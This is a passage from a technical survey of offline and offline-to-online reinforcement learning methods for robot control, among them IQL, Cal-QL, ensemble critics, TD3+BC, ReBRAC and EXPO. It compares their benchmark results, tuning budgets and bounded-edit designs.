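The critic then trains towards *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) with ordinary squared error. Kostrikov and colleagues keep the two steps separate because taking an expectile of the targets themselves would overestimate the value of actions whose outcomes depend on luck. If a push succeeds half the time, a high expectile over its outcomes would be close to 1, while squared error correctly gives 0.5.

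IQL was tested on data from a U-shaped maze, with one ideal run and 99 random ones, to see whether it could find good behaviour in poor data. A method that evaluated the behaviour policy and improved on it only once produced values that fell too fast with distance from the goal. IQL's values, with τ = 0.95, were close to the true optimal values.

IQL trains its policy by weighted cloning, as AWR does. It weights each recorded action by exp(*k*(*Q* − *V*)), with *k* = 3 for the walking and hopping robots and 10 for AntMaze. The policy does not influence the critic. A million IQL updates took 20 minutes, compared with 80 for a CQL implementation in the same framework. Newer flow policies, such as the one in *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026), still use *V* as their starting point.

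### IDQL

*IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) derives the policy whose values IQL learns. This policy is the behaviour policy with each action's probability reweighted by τ if the action's value is above *V* and by 1 − τ if it is below. At τ = 0.7 in the block task, it goes right 69% of the time, left 30% and straight 1%.

Standard IQL can't represent that policy, because it fits a single normal distribution. With *k* = 3, the fitted mean is a speed of 0.10, which hits the block. The critic can't adapt to the mismatch either, because its training never uses the fitted policy.

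IDQL trains a diffusion policy to clone the data, without weighting the examples, and trains IQL's critic separately. To act, it samples several actions from the policy and takes the one with the highest *Q*, as EMaQ does. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues also tried weighting the examples when training the diffusion policy, but this didn't help. Very flexible models can raise the likelihood of every training example regardless of its weight.

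EMaQ samples from its clone both to train the critic and to act. IDQL samples only when it acts, so tuning its settings takes less compute. The critic must then value actions that may not be in the data, which it does not do during training. Like EMaQ, IDQL can therefore pick strange actions that the critic overvalues.

### Disagreement between critics

Critics tend to disagree where data are scarce, which is why BCQ favours the lower of its two estimates. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, turned this disagreement into a stronger penalty by giving SAC *N* critics instead of two and using the lowest estimate, both in the target and to train the actor. They call the method SAC-*N*. If the critics' estimates follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and spread σ, the lowest is on average about

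*m* − *c*σ,

where *c* is roughly 0.6 for two critics, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for 500.

Suppose the critics' value estimates average 0.90 for a familiar speed of 0.80, with a spread of 0.01, and 5.00 for an unfamiliar speed of 0.40, with a spread of 2. With ten critics, the lowest estimate for 0.40 is about 1.9, so the actor still prefers that speed. With 500 critics, it drops to about −1.1 while the lowest estimate for 0.80 barely changes, so the actor prefers 0.80. But if the critics made nearly the same mistake at 0.40, with a spread of only 0.2, the lowest of 500 estimates would still be about 4.4.

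An and colleagues needed 200 to 500 critics on some Hopper datasets, consistent with Kumar and colleagues' finding that 20 critics still overestimated values there. The problem arises at actions close to the recorded ones. All the critics fit the same values at recorded actions, so if their slopes are also alike, their estimates will also be similar at nearby actions missing from the data. An and colleagues' second method, EDAC, adds a loss that pushes the critics' slopes apart, and it needed fewer than 50 critics on Hopper.

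| Method, Hopper medium data | Time per 1,000 updates | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.4 s | 1.3 GB |
| EDAC | 30.8 s | 1.8 GB |
| CQL | 38.2 s | 1.4 GB |
| SAC with 500 critics | 44.1 s | 5.1 GB |

Using 500 critics only doubled the training time, because a GPU can run them in parallel. But these critics were small, and memory use would matter more for a large network that processes camera images. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes ensemble size as SAC-*N*'s drawback.

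An and colleagues found that both their ensemble methods chose a wider range of actions than CQL, since an unfamiliar action is penalised little if the critics agree on its value.

### The drop when interaction begins

Low value estimates do no harm offline as long as they rank actions correctly, but they can become a problem once the agent starts collecting new data. Suppose CQL has trained the arm to go right, which is worth 0.90 but has an estimate of only 0.30. While exploring, the arm tries a glancing push that works half the time. The new data raise that push's estimate towards 0.50, and once it passes 0.30, the actor switches to this worse action. It switches back only when the estimate for going right has risen too.

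Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, saw this pattern on a simulated pick-and-place task. CQL's success rate fell as soon as online training began, and recovered while the critic's estimates were rising to the true range. TD3+BC, IQL and AWAC instead improved slowly on that task.

Their remedy changes one line of CQL. In the part of the loss that pushes estimates down, Cal-QL replaces *Q*(*s*, *a*) with

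max(*Q*(*s*, *a*), *V*^μ(*s*)),

where *V*^μ(*s*) is the behaviour policy's value, which can simply be the return recorded after that state. Once an estimate is below *V*^μ(*s*), lowering it further no longer reduces this term, so the push stops. In the block task *V*^μ is about 0.84. With a floor there, the glancing push at 0.50 can't displace going right. A move worth 0.87 still could, but that would cost little.

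Nakamoto and colleagues compared the methods on 11 maze, kitchen and manipulation tasks. They measured regret, the average shortfall from a perfect score during online training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Average score before → after | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 → 90 | 0.22 |
| IQL | 50 → 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL | 42 → 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL, then SAC without the penalty | 42 → 29 | 0.69 |

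Switching the penalty off when online training started worked much worse than keeping it. The floor made the most difference on the pen task, where CQL fell from 55 to 13 and Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99.

A further experiment tests the explanation more directly by comparing two datasets from mazes of the same size. In the first, a scripted controller always walked from one fixed start to one fixed goal. CQL's estimates were far too low on this dataset, and its performance dropped and never recovered, while Cal-QL's performance did not drop. The second dataset was varied, and CQL's estimates were already high enough, so Cal-QL's floor almost never applied and the two methods performed alike. *FORCE* (2026) has since applied Cal-QL to a larger model, using it for the offline stage of training a robot's vision-language-action model.

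Estimates that are too low can't be the only problem, however. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Perspective of Q-value Estimation on Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, measured estimates on state-action pairs that the trained policies collected online. Compared with an online SAC agent, CQL and TD3+BC usually overestimated the values of these pairs, and only EDAC underestimated them. This doesn't necessarily contradict Nakamoto and colleagues, who averaged over the recorded data, because CQL's penalty applies only in recorded states and doesn't hold estimates down in new ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that CQL, TD3+BC and EDAC all ranked actions less accurately than the SAC agent, which a floor on the estimates does little to correct.

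*OGPO* (2026) also reports both overestimates and underestimates at the switch to online training. IQL has no term that pushes values down, yet in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) its performance on Hopper dropped drastically at the start of online training before recovering. *ANCHOR* (2026) points to the data as another cause. With CQL, leaving the offline data out of the online training batches often caused a sharp early drop.

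Cal-QL's floor also comes from the old task, so it may be wrong for a new one. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Cal-QL's early drop on one HalfCheetah dataset was about eight times as large when the online task differed from the offline task as when the two were the same. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes discarding the offline critic and starting a new one, which is briefly warmed up on the offline data so that it doesn't ruin the policy.

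### Limiting the action or lowering its value

An edit bound of 0.05 around a proposed speed of 0.80 keeps the arm between 0.75 and 0.85, however highly the critic values a speed outside that range. Conservative estimates don't guarantee such a limit. In the CQL example, the best policy went straight 9% of the time when the target for going straight was 1.20, but with the same α and a target of 5.00, it would go straight 83% of the time. An ensemble fails in a similar way when its critics share a mistake. Conservatism protects the arm only if the method detects that an action is unfamiliar and lowers its value by more than the error.

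Limiting the action does not correct the critic. Kumar and colleagues trained BEAR, which constrains the policy, on expert data from Hopper and compared the critic's estimates for recorded actions with its highest estimate among random ones. The highest random estimate was larger, the gap grew throughout training, and the policy eventually got worse. With CQL, the recorded actions generally had the higher estimates and performance didn't collapse.

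## How BCQ, TD3+BC and their successors compare

Of the eight methods in the table below, only BCQ sets a hard limit on how far an action can move. The others discourage departures from the data without forbidding them. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues timed four of the eight with closely matched code in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (2025). The table gives those times as multiples of TD3+BC's time, which was 3.1 minutes for a million updates. "Extra networks" means those beyond an actor and its critics.

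| Method | What it constrains | Hard or soft | Extra networks | Main settings | Training time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Actions, to sampled proposals plus small edits | Hard | Generative model; an editing network replaces the actor | β, number of proposals | Not timed; many proposals per update | The critic overvalues a strange proposal |
| BEAR | Distance between samples from the policy and the data | Soft in practice | Generative model | Threshold, similarity function | Not timed; samples from two models | Decline in long runs |
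| BRAC | Distance from the behaviour policy | Soft | Model of the behaviour policy | Penalty weight, learning rate | Not timed | Poor results if the weight is wrong |
| TD3+BC | Squared distance from recorded actions | Soft | None | α | 1 | Averages conflicting actions |
| CQL | Value estimates of unfamiliar actions | Soft | None | α, number of sampled actions | 3.2 | Estimates far too low; results hard to reproduce |
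| IQL | Training of critic and policy, to recorded actions | Soft | State-value network | τ, *k* | 1.3 | A single normal distribution averages two routes |
| ReBRAC | Squared distance, in actor and critic | Soft | None, but deeper | Two penalty weights | 2.2 | Needs tuning for each task |
| Flow Q-learning | Squared distance from a cloned flow policy | Soft | Flow policy | Penalty weight | Not timed; several flow steps per update | May keep a worse route |

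Published training times depend heavily on software. CORL, a 2022 library that keeps each method in a single file, takes 42.5 minutes to train TD3+BC on the same GPU and 8.7 minutes to train ReBRAC. ReBRAC is therefore about five times faster than TD3+BC in CORL, but it takes about twice as long in Jackson and colleagues' library.

### BCQ against TD3+BC

Fujimoto and Gu left BCQ out of their main comparison, but Seno and Imai (2021) ran both BCQ and TD3+BC in one library, *d3rlpy*. They trained each method with its published settings for 500,000 updates on version 0 of twelve D4RL walking and hopping datasets, using ten random seeds. The table shows their scores averaged over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

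| Data (version 0) | BCQ | BEAR | TD3+BC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.7 | 5.7 | 8.1 | 14.2 | 10.4 |
| Medium | 46.8 | 42.9 | 71.7 | 56.5 | 44.0 |
| Medium-replay | 23.4 | 26.2 | 33.5 | 31.7 | 31.1 |
| Medium-expert | 71.7 | 60.8 | 97.5 | 56.3 | 86.6 |
| All twelve | 36.9 | 33.9 | 52.7 | 39.7 | 43.0 |

TD3+BC beat BCQ on 11 of the 12 datasets. On the other, random data for Walker2d, both scored below 5. The widest gaps were on Walker2d's medium-expert data (91.0 against 43.6) and Hopper's medium data (95.9 against 52.5). Seno and Imai report two different BCQ scores for HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, 39.0 and 16.1. The table uses the higher score, which is close to an earlier published result.

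The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because the published settings also differ in batch size (256 records for TD3+BC and 100 for BCQ) and network size, and only TD3+BC standardised the states. Still, if both methods are used as published, TD3+BC will probably do better on data like these.

BCQ and TD3+BC perform similarly in mazes. On the two datasets for version 0 of AntMaze's smallest maze, BCQ scored 78.9 and 55.0 in tests by Fu and colleagues, and TD3+BC scored 78.6 and 71.4 in Fujimoto and Gu's. TD3+BC's scores had standard deviations of 33.3 and 20.7 across seeds, so even the gap on the second dataset is weak evidence of a difference. Neither method scored above 11 in the larger mazes.

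No test compares BCQ and TD3+BC on human demonstrations under a common set-up. Fu and colleagues gave BCQ 25 demonstrations of a simulated hand twirling a pen (version 0), and it scored 68.9, against 34.4 for behaviour cloning. On the same dataset, Kang and colleagues measured 5.9 for TD3+BC and 79.6 for cloning. The two teams' cloning scores differ by 45 points, so comparing one team's BCQ score with the other's TD3+BC score is meaningless. BCQ learned almost nothing from human demonstrations in the same hand's other three tasks.

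The kitchen tasks also start from human demonstrations, and both methods did worse than cloning there. On the three version 0 datasets, Fu and colleagues reported scores of 8.1, 18.9 and 8.1 for BCQ, and Kang and colleagues reported 2.2, 0.7 and 0.0 for TD3+BC. BCQ did much better in the EMaQ comparison, where it beat cloning on two of the three datasets with a pretrained generative model and the best settings for each task.

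TD3+BC needs continuous actions, so BCQ's closest competitor on Atari games is CQL. Fujimoto and colleagues had found that discrete BCQ performed best on recordings from a single agent. Seno and Imai instead used 500,000 steps drawn from an agent's whole training history, and CQL beat BCQ in four of five games, including Breakout, where it scored 89.8 points to BCQ's 40.7. BCQ still outperformed a standard algorithm without a constraint in all five games.

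### Dataset versions can reverse a ranking

Fujimoto and Gu ran TD3+BC with the same settings on versions 0 and 2 of the D4RL data. Its score on Hopper's medium data fell from 99.5 on version 0 to 59.3 on version 2, while its score on Walker2d's medium-replay data rose from 25.2 to 81.8. These changes are hard to see in the total over 15 datasets, which rose only from 979.3 to 1,013.2.

Version 0 of the datasets can make TD3+BC look much better than IQL. In Seno and Imai's tests on version 0 of Hopper's medium dataset, TD3+BC scored 95.9 and IQL 31.1. When Tarasov and colleagues retuned both methods for the ReBRAC study, IQL was slightly ahead on Hopper's medium dataset, at 65.2 to 60.9. Their score tables don't give the dataset version, but TD3+BC's 60.9 fits version 2 and is far below its version 0 score.

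### Later re-evaluations

Three later studies each ran several methods under common conditions. Kang and colleagues rewrote eight algorithms in one framework and averaged each method's last few evaluations, so that an unstable method couldn't benefit from a lucky final result. Their version of CQL also had improved settings. Tarasov and colleagues chose settings for each dataset using four seeds, then measured performance on ten new seeds. They copied CQL's scores from earlier papers. Jackson and colleagues checked their own implementations on the walking and hopping tasks with five seeds.

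The table converts the results to average scores per dataset.

| Study | Datasets | Version | Cloning | TD3+BC | IQL | CQL | ReBRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 9 walking and hopping | 2 | 52.2 | 66.4 | 76.7 | 79.8 | – |
| Tarasov and colleagues | 18 walking and hopping | Unlabelled, fits 2 | – | 70.3 | 72.9 | 73.6 | 81.2 |
| Jackson and colleagues | 15 walking and hopping | Unlabelled, fits 2 | 52.5 | 67.8 | 69.9 | 42.2 | 77.4 |
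| Kang and colleagues | 6 AntMaze | 0 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 64.0 | 14.8 | – |
| Tarasov and colleagues | 6 AntMaze | Unlabelled | – | 28.7 | 58.3 | 50.6 | 76.8 |
| Tarasov and colleagues | 12 simulated hand | Unlabelled | 36.7 | 49.9 | 53.4 | 40.3 | 58.6 |
| Kang and colleagues | 3 kitchen | 0 | 50.1 | 1.0 | 51.1 | 42.8 | – |

ReBRAC has the highest average of these methods in every comparison that includes it. Tarasov and colleagues invented it, so their results call for some caution, but Jackson and colleagues' separate implementation supports the result for walking and hopping. IQL is rarely first, but its average is never far behind except in the mazes, where ReBRAC leads it by 18.5 points.

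CQL is much harder to rank. Its average score on the walking and hopping tasks ranges from 42.2 to 79.8 depending on who ran it. In AntMaze, Kang and colleagues followed the official code and searched carefully for good settings, but reached only 14.8, compared with the published 50.6.

Jackson and colleagues also tested ten algorithms on nine datasets covering walking, hand manipulation, a kitchen and mazes. ReBRAC came first at some tuning budget on five datasets and IQL on four, but no method did well on all nine. The researchers recommend ReBRAC and IQL as baselines for new work. Three methods that learn a model of the environment did worse than behaviour cloning on every dataset outside walking and hopping. These methods had originally been tested only on walking and hopping tasks, so success on those tasks is weak evidence that a method will work on others.

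They then combined the two leaders, ReBRAC and IQL, in TD3-AWR, which weights ReBRAC's cloning term towards better actions, as IQL does. TD3-AWR outperformed ReBRAC at every tuning budget on six of the nine datasets and did worse at every budget on one. It outperformed IQL at every budget on seven. That would make TD3-AWR the leader in this comparison, although its inventors ran the test.

Flow Q-learning isn't in any of these re-evaluations. Much of the evidence for it comes from its own paper's tests on OGBench, a newer benchmark built around reaching specified goals. Its ranking against a well-tuned ReBRAC is therefore less certain than the ranking of the older methods.

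*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning (2026)* still uses D4RL, and reports AntMaze scores as the number of successes in 100 attempts. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, that count has a standard error of 5 points from chance alone, and variation between training runs adds more. A small lead on AntMaze is therefore not a good reason to choose one method over another.

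### How much comes from the algorithm

New methods usually also change network sizes, learning rates and other details. Fujimoto and Gu removed such changes from CQL and Fisher-BRC while keeping their central ideas, and performance dropped sharply on many tasks. For CQL, the removed changes included a deeper network, a period of pure behaviour cloning before the main training, and choosing the best of several sampled actions at test time.

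A better penalty weight alone doesn't account for ReBRAC's 11-point lead over TD3+BC. Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on 15 version 2 datasets with one setting for all of them, and it averaged 67.5. Tarasov and colleagues tuned it separately for each of the corresponding datasets, and it averaged 66.9, even though tuning raised its score on HalfCheetah's random data from 11.0 to 30.9. ReBRAC averaged 78.0 on the same 15. The two teams used different code and seeds, so the small drop in TD3+BC's average isn't meaningful.

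ReBRAC's components depend on one another, so the loss from removing one doesn't measure its share of the rest of the improvement. When Tarasov and colleagues removed one component at a time, the losses from removing layer normalisation, the extra layer and the critic's penalty added up to far more than ReBRAC's 14-point lead over retuned TD3+BC, which has none of the three. ReBRAC without layer normalisation even scored 20 points below TD3+BC.

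The same change can also help one method and harm another. Layer normalisation, which greatly improved critic-regularised regression, slightly lowered the scores of CQL and IQL in Kang and colleagues' tests. Rescaling the rewards helped IQL but hurt CQL and critic-regularised regression. Each of five unfavourable choices for IQL, including the policy's learning rate and the reward scale, reduced its total score by 14% to 17%. That is about 100 points or more, compared with IQL's 92-point lead over TD3+BC in the same study.

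Scores also depend on when training stops. Kang and colleagues measured a total of 597.7 for TD3+BC on the nine walking and hopping datasets using a running average, but 737.8 when they took the best result from each training run. The second total is higher than any method's running average. Picking the best moment requires testing the policy throughout training, which an offline learner can't do.

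### Rankings under a limited tuning budget

Someone with a real robot can test only a few policies before choosing one, but many papers on offline learning report results after extensive tuning in a simulator, without counting the test episodes used. Fu and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed tuning on some D4RL tasks and measuring performance on others, but later work often tuned on the test task.

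Jackson and colleagues reported each method's performance as a function of the number of test episodes. For each method and dataset, they trained 20 policies with settings drawn at random from a fixed range and recorded many episodes from each. They then simulated a user choosing among eight of these policies. A bandit algorithm chose which policy to test next, favouring those that had scored well or had few tests, and each test gave the score of one episode. After each test, they recorded the true average score of the policy that looked best so far. They repeated this 500 times with different sets of eight.

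A method with many possible settings can do badly when the user has the budget to try only a few policies, even if its best settings are excellent. In these tests, the weight on ReBRAC's actor penalty ranged from 0.0005 to 1, while TD3+BC's α ranged only from 1 to 4. Tarasov and colleagues found that on expert data for hammering with the simulated hand, IQL led if the user could try one or two policies, and ReBRAC led from three onwards. Plain cloning becomes competitive at very small budgets, as Kurenkov and Kolesnikov had concluded earlier.

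More testing can lead to a worse choice at first. Suppose one policy always scores 80, and another scores 100 half the time and 40 otherwise, for an average of 70. After one episode each, the worse policy looks better half the time. If the user tests one steady policy and seven erratic ones, at least one erratic policy will score 100 on its first try more than 99% of the time. Jackson and colleagues found erratic policies like these among those that ReBRAC had trained on Hopper's medium data. The selected policy got worse during the first round of tests, and the drop grew with the number of candidates.

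A user with few test episodes may therefore do better to try fewer policies and test each several times. IQL is also a reasonable first choice, but only if its published settings suit the task, because it is sensitive to learning rates and reward scales.

### Matching the constraint to the data

With narrow expert data, the aim is mostly to avoid doing worse than cloning. On the three expert walking and hopping datasets in Jackson and colleagues' check, cloning averaged 103.7, TD3+BC 105.9, IQL 104.8 and ReBRAC 109.0. CQL averaged 2.4, although the scores Tarasov and colleagues copied for it average 104.4. Both figures can be right if CQL works only with suitable settings. A penalty that pulls the policy towards recorded actions still gives something close to cloning when the critic is poor, but CQL's policy is guided only by the critic.

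Hard limits don't guarantee good imitation either. On the version 0 expert data for moving a ball with the simulated hand, BCQ scored 41.6, while behaviour cloning scored 101.3 and BEAR scored 98.6.

Data of mixed quality call for a method that can ignore the bad records, but TD3+BC pulls the policy equally towards all of them. Fujimoto and Gu mixed random and expert data in equal parts (version 0), and TD3+BC scored 28.8 on Walker2d, against 100.3 for CQL. But on HalfCheetah TD3+BC led by 101.9 to 73.3, so equal weighting doesn't always lead to poor results. Discarding bad data can be enough by itself. Kang and colleagues cloned only the 10% of recordings with the highest returns and averaged 69.8 on version 2 of the walking and hopping data, slightly above TD3+BC's 66.4.

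A constraint may be unnecessary if the data include an agent's whole learning history. Kang and colleagues also used six tasks from RL Unplugged, a benchmark built from such histories. Unconstrained SAC had a total return of 3,090, compared with 3,077 for IQL, 2,426 for TD3+BC and 2,077 for CQL. On the D4RL walking and hopping data, which mostly come from one or two fixed policies, SAC almost completely failed. IQL did well on both, probably because weighted cloning can concentrate on rare good actions without estimating the value of unrecorded ones. Despite its high total on RL Unplugged, SAC did badly on one running task, earning 240 where TD3+BC earned 755.

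When people do the same task in several distinct ways, there is a good argument for Flow Q-learning or for sampling from a flexible model, as BCQ and IDQL do. None of the benchmark averages above tests that argument cleanly. TD3+BC's near-zero kitchen scores are more likely due to its critic than to averaging conflicting demonstrations, because IQL's policy can also average and it did about as well as cloning there. With such data, it is worth checking directly whether the policy follows one route or averages several.

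Some tasks require stitching, which means joining parts of different recordings. Cloning successful attempts can't work when no recording completes the whole task, as in the kitchen's "mixed" dataset. On AntMaze version 0, cloning the best tenth of the recordings averaged 21.4, while IQL averaged 64.0.

TD3+BC and ReBRAC both penalise squared distance from recorded actions, yet they averaged 28.7 and 76.8 in Tarasov and colleagues' maze tests, so the constraint itself doesn't seem to prevent stitching. ReBRAC's score depends heavily on its higher discount factor. For a long task, the critic's ability to propagate value from the end of one recording back to the beginning of another is the first thing to check.

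## Bounded edits to a pretrained policy during online learning

BCQ's design can also work online, while the robot keeps practising. The pretrained (base) policy keeps learning by imitation or stays frozen, and a second, much smaller network learns to make bounded edits to its actions. *EXPO* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion policy as the base.

### Why diffusion and flow policies are hard to train against a critic

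An ordinary actor computes its action in one pass, but a flow policy with *K* steps repeats

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ + *v*(*x*ₖ, *k*, *s*)/*K*,

starting from noise *x*₀ and ending at the action. Adjusting the network changes every step, and a change at an early step passes through all the later ones. In one dimension, each later step multiplies the change by 1 + *v′*/*K*, where *v′* is the slope of the velocity. If that factor is 1.5 throughout a ten-step policy, a change at the first step is about 38 times as large by the end. If it is 0.5, only 0.2% of the change is left. The critic's gradient can therefore explode or vanish on its way back through the steps.

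*OGPO* tested this on simulated arm tasks, where training a flow policy through all of its steps often failed completely. The gradient of *Q* can also be inaccurate near contact.

EXPO trains the base policy only by imitation, so the critic's gradient never passes through it. That gradient instead trains a small edit network that produces its output in one pass. This makes training much more stable, but the edit network still follows the slope of *Q*, so errors in *Q* near contact still matter.

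### EXPO step by step

EXPO needs a dataset, such as demonstrations, and can start from a base policy already trained on it by behaviour cloning. The edit network and ten critics start from random weights, because many pretrained robot policies come without a critic.

1. The base policy proposes eight actions for the current state.
2. For each proposal *a*, the edit network draws an edit *e* from a normal distribution that depends on *s* and *a*. The algorithm scales the edit to lie between −β and β in every dimension.
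3. The critic scores all 16 candidates (eight originals and eight edited versions), and the robot executes the one with the highest estimate.
4. The result goes into the replay buffer.
5. The critics make 20 updates. Their target is *r* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a**), where *a** is the best of 16 candidates in the new state, generated and chosen in the same way.
6. The base policy makes one update, towards imitating the actions in a batch from the buffer. The edit network also makes one, to increase *Q*(*s*, *a* + *e*) − α log π(*e*|*s*, *a*).

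The second term in step 6 is SAC's entropy bonus, which makes the robot explore around each proposal. Training a policy only to imitate does not encourage it to try new actions.

Choosing among candidate actions also lets the robot respond quickly to changes in the critic. If the critic starts to rate going right more highly than the alternatives, the robot can go right at the next step, as long as one of the candidates goes right. An ordinary actor would need many updates first.

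This sampling takes a lot of compute. A batch of 256 records needs 2,048 proposals, and each takes ten denoising steps, so one critic update runs about 20,000 inputs through the base policy. With 20 updates per control step, the total is about 410,000 inputs. Dong and colleagues list this compute requirement as a limitation.

### Line by line against BCQ

| | BCQ | EXPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Fixed dataset | Dataset plus new experience |
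| Source of proposals | VAE, trained by imitation | Diffusion policy, trained by imitation |
| What it imitates | The fixed dataset | The dataset and the robot's own recent actions |
| Edit | A single value for each proposal | A random draw, with an entropy bonus |
| Candidates | 10 edited actions | 8 originals and 8 edited actions |
| Choice when acting | Highest estimate | Highest estimate |
| Choice in the target | Highest estimate | Highest estimate |
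| Value in the target | 0.75 × the lower of two critics + 0.25 × the higher | The lower of two critics drawn from ten |
| Edit bound β | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.7 |

Keeping the original actions as candidates is a safeguard early in training, when the edits are close to random. BCQ has to use the edited version of every proposal, while EXPO can keep the original action when the critic scores the edit lower. The safeguard doesn't help if the critic overvalues a harmful edit, at least until the robot has tried it.

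The difference in what the base imitates matters more, because it changes what β limits.

### Frozen and retrained bases

Suppose the base policy proposes a speed of 0.2, the best speed is 0.6, and β is 0.1. If the base policy is frozen, the robot can never go faster than 0.3. Reaching 0.6 would take a β of at least 0.4, and that larger bound would also apply in states where the base policy is already right.

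If the base policy keeps learning, the range of actions the edits can reach moves with it. The robot tries 0.3, finds it better, and records it. Once the base has learned to propose 0.3, the edits can reach 0.4. The base then learns 0.4, and two more rounds bring the robot to 0.6.

The buffer still contains the old actions, which could slow this down. A base policy that averaged equal numbers of actions at speeds 0.2 and 0.3 would propose 0.25. A diffusion policy can propose both speeds, and the critic then picks the better one. With eight proposals, at least one will be 0.3 more than 99% of the time if half of the relevant records are 0.3, and 57% of the time if only a tenth are. So the box can start to move well before the new action is common in the buffer.

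However, each intermediate action has to score higher with the critic than the last. If 0.4 drives the hand into the block, small edits won't move the policy past it to 0.6. Retraining also weakens the guarantee, because β then limits only how far the robot can move from its own recent behaviour, much as PPO limits each update. A persistent critic error can therefore lead the policy far from where it started.

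### Twelve sparse-reward tasks

Dong and colleagues tested EXPO on 12 simulated tasks that give a reward only for success. Four are AntMaze tasks, which use a medium and a large maze with two datasets for each. Three use the Adroit hand to spin a pen, open a door and relocate a ball. The other five use a single robot arm to lift a block, sort a can, fit a tool onto a square peg, thread a needle and stack cubes. Dong and colleagues ran each method with three random seeds.

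Averaged over the tasks, EXPO learned up to two to three times as fast as earlier methods, measured in environment steps. Without any pretraining, it beat RLPD on almost every task. RLPD is a strong online method that trains a simple Gaussian policy on a mixture of demonstrations and new experience. EXPO's advantage probably comes from imitation, because its base policy quickly learns useful behaviour that RLPD takes a long time to find even when the data contains it.

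In a second set of tests, the methods could pretrain before learning online. EXPO's performance didn't drop much when online learning began, although its critics and edit network were untrained. On the five arm tasks, all the other pretrained methods got worse overall at that point. IDQL mostly failed to improve online in the mazes and on the hand tasks. Cal-QL did well in the easier mazes but learned slowly on harder tasks.

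EXPO can also learn online without the original dataset, at least on easy tasks. For lifting and can sorting, the researchers discarded the demonstrations after pretraining and replaced them with the same number of attempts by the base policy. EXPO learned about as fast as it had with the demonstrations. Cal-QL pretraining followed by SAC did not solve either task under the same conditions.

### Removing parts of EXPO

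Without the edit network, the robot picks the best of several actions proposed by the base policy, as in EMaQ. On the pen task, this version's performance levelled off much lower, since nothing made it explore beyond the data. The edits also mattered on the square-peg task, where a cloned policy already succeeds fairly often and the robot mainly needs finer control.

In another test, the robot still chose the best of 16 candidates when acting, but the critic's target used a single action from the base policy, and learning on the can and peg tasks became much slower. Suppose the base policy's proposals in some state have an average value of 0.5 and the best candidate has a value of 0.9. A target that uses one proposal values that state at 0.5 on average, even though the robot will choose the action with a value of 0.9. The critic then undervalues any action that leads to that state.

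EXPO's results also depend on the dataset. The researchers trained it on the square-peg task with different numbers of demonstrations and compared the results with policies trained by behaviour cloning on the same data. The better the cloned policy, the better EXPO did after a million steps. This is a weakness, because both the proposals and the edits around them depend on the base policy having learned something useful.

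It also explains EXPO's worst result, which was on relocating a ball, the only task where EXPO did not learn faster than RLPD. The dataset for that task is so narrow that a policy learns very little by imitating it.

A modified version helps with poor data. Instead of always taking the best candidate, it gives candidate *i* the probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(κ*Q*ᵢ) / Σ exp(κ*Q*ⱼ),

where a smaller κ makes the choice more random. A diffusion policy has no simple formula for its entropy, but these probabilities do, so the method can add an entropy bonus to the critic's target. On the square-peg task, it learned a nearly perfect policy from data whose clone succeeded less than 10% of the time.

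### Choosing the edit bound

Dong and colleagues tried edit bounds of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and used the following values.

| Tasks | β without pretraining | β with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Needle threading and cube stacking | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lifting, can and square peg | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Adroit hand | 0.7 | 0.7 |

They recommend starting with β at 0.05 or 0.1 if the data are good, and at 0.5 or 0.7 if the robot has to explore to find a good strategy. In tests on lifting and the square peg, β affected performance enough that they advise tuning it for each task. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot every value tried takes practice time.

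With β = 0.7, an action of 0 can become anything from −0.7 to 0.7, which is 70% of the range. EXPO's success on the pen and door tasks is therefore weak evidence for small edits. EXPO seems to have benefited there from a base policy that supplies reasonable starting points and from plenty of freedom to move away from them.

### Methods that freeze the base

Freezing the base is simpler, because the edit network can be trained without access to the base's internals. Further training also can't erase what the base has learned. Policy Decorator (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) adds bounded edits to a frozen base and applies them more often as training goes on. The edits are close to random at first, so applying them rarely lets the robot keep succeeding while the critic learns.

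Policy Decorator edits a whole action chunk at once. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead edits each action just before the robot executes it. Its method, ResFiT, runs on a humanoid with two five-fingered hands, whose actions each consist of 29 numbers. The base policy's chunks contain 870 numbers, but the edit network only has to learn to edit 29 at a time. It also receives a new observation at every step, so it can correct a movement in the middle of a chunk.

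In simulation, ResFiT learned to put a lid on a box in about 200,000 steps, while training the edits with PPO, which can't reuse old experience, took 40 million. ResFiT also reached near-perfect success on four other tasks, including one where two hands load a coffee machine. Every method without action chunks failed on the coffee machine task.

Another baseline started from the same pretrained policy and kept cloning its own successful attempts, with no critic. It was stable but barely improved. Ankile and colleagues suspect that the failures came from a lack of precision, which is hard to gain without explicitly maximising value. This fits EXPO's results without edits. Retraining the base policy shifts the range of actions that bounded edits can reach, but another mechanism is needed to find the better actions.

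On the real humanoid, the researchers compared the base and improved policies from matched starting positions, and the evaluator didn't know which policy was running.

| Task | Base policy | After ResFiT | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a woolly ball in a box | 14% | 64% | 134 attempts, about 15 min |
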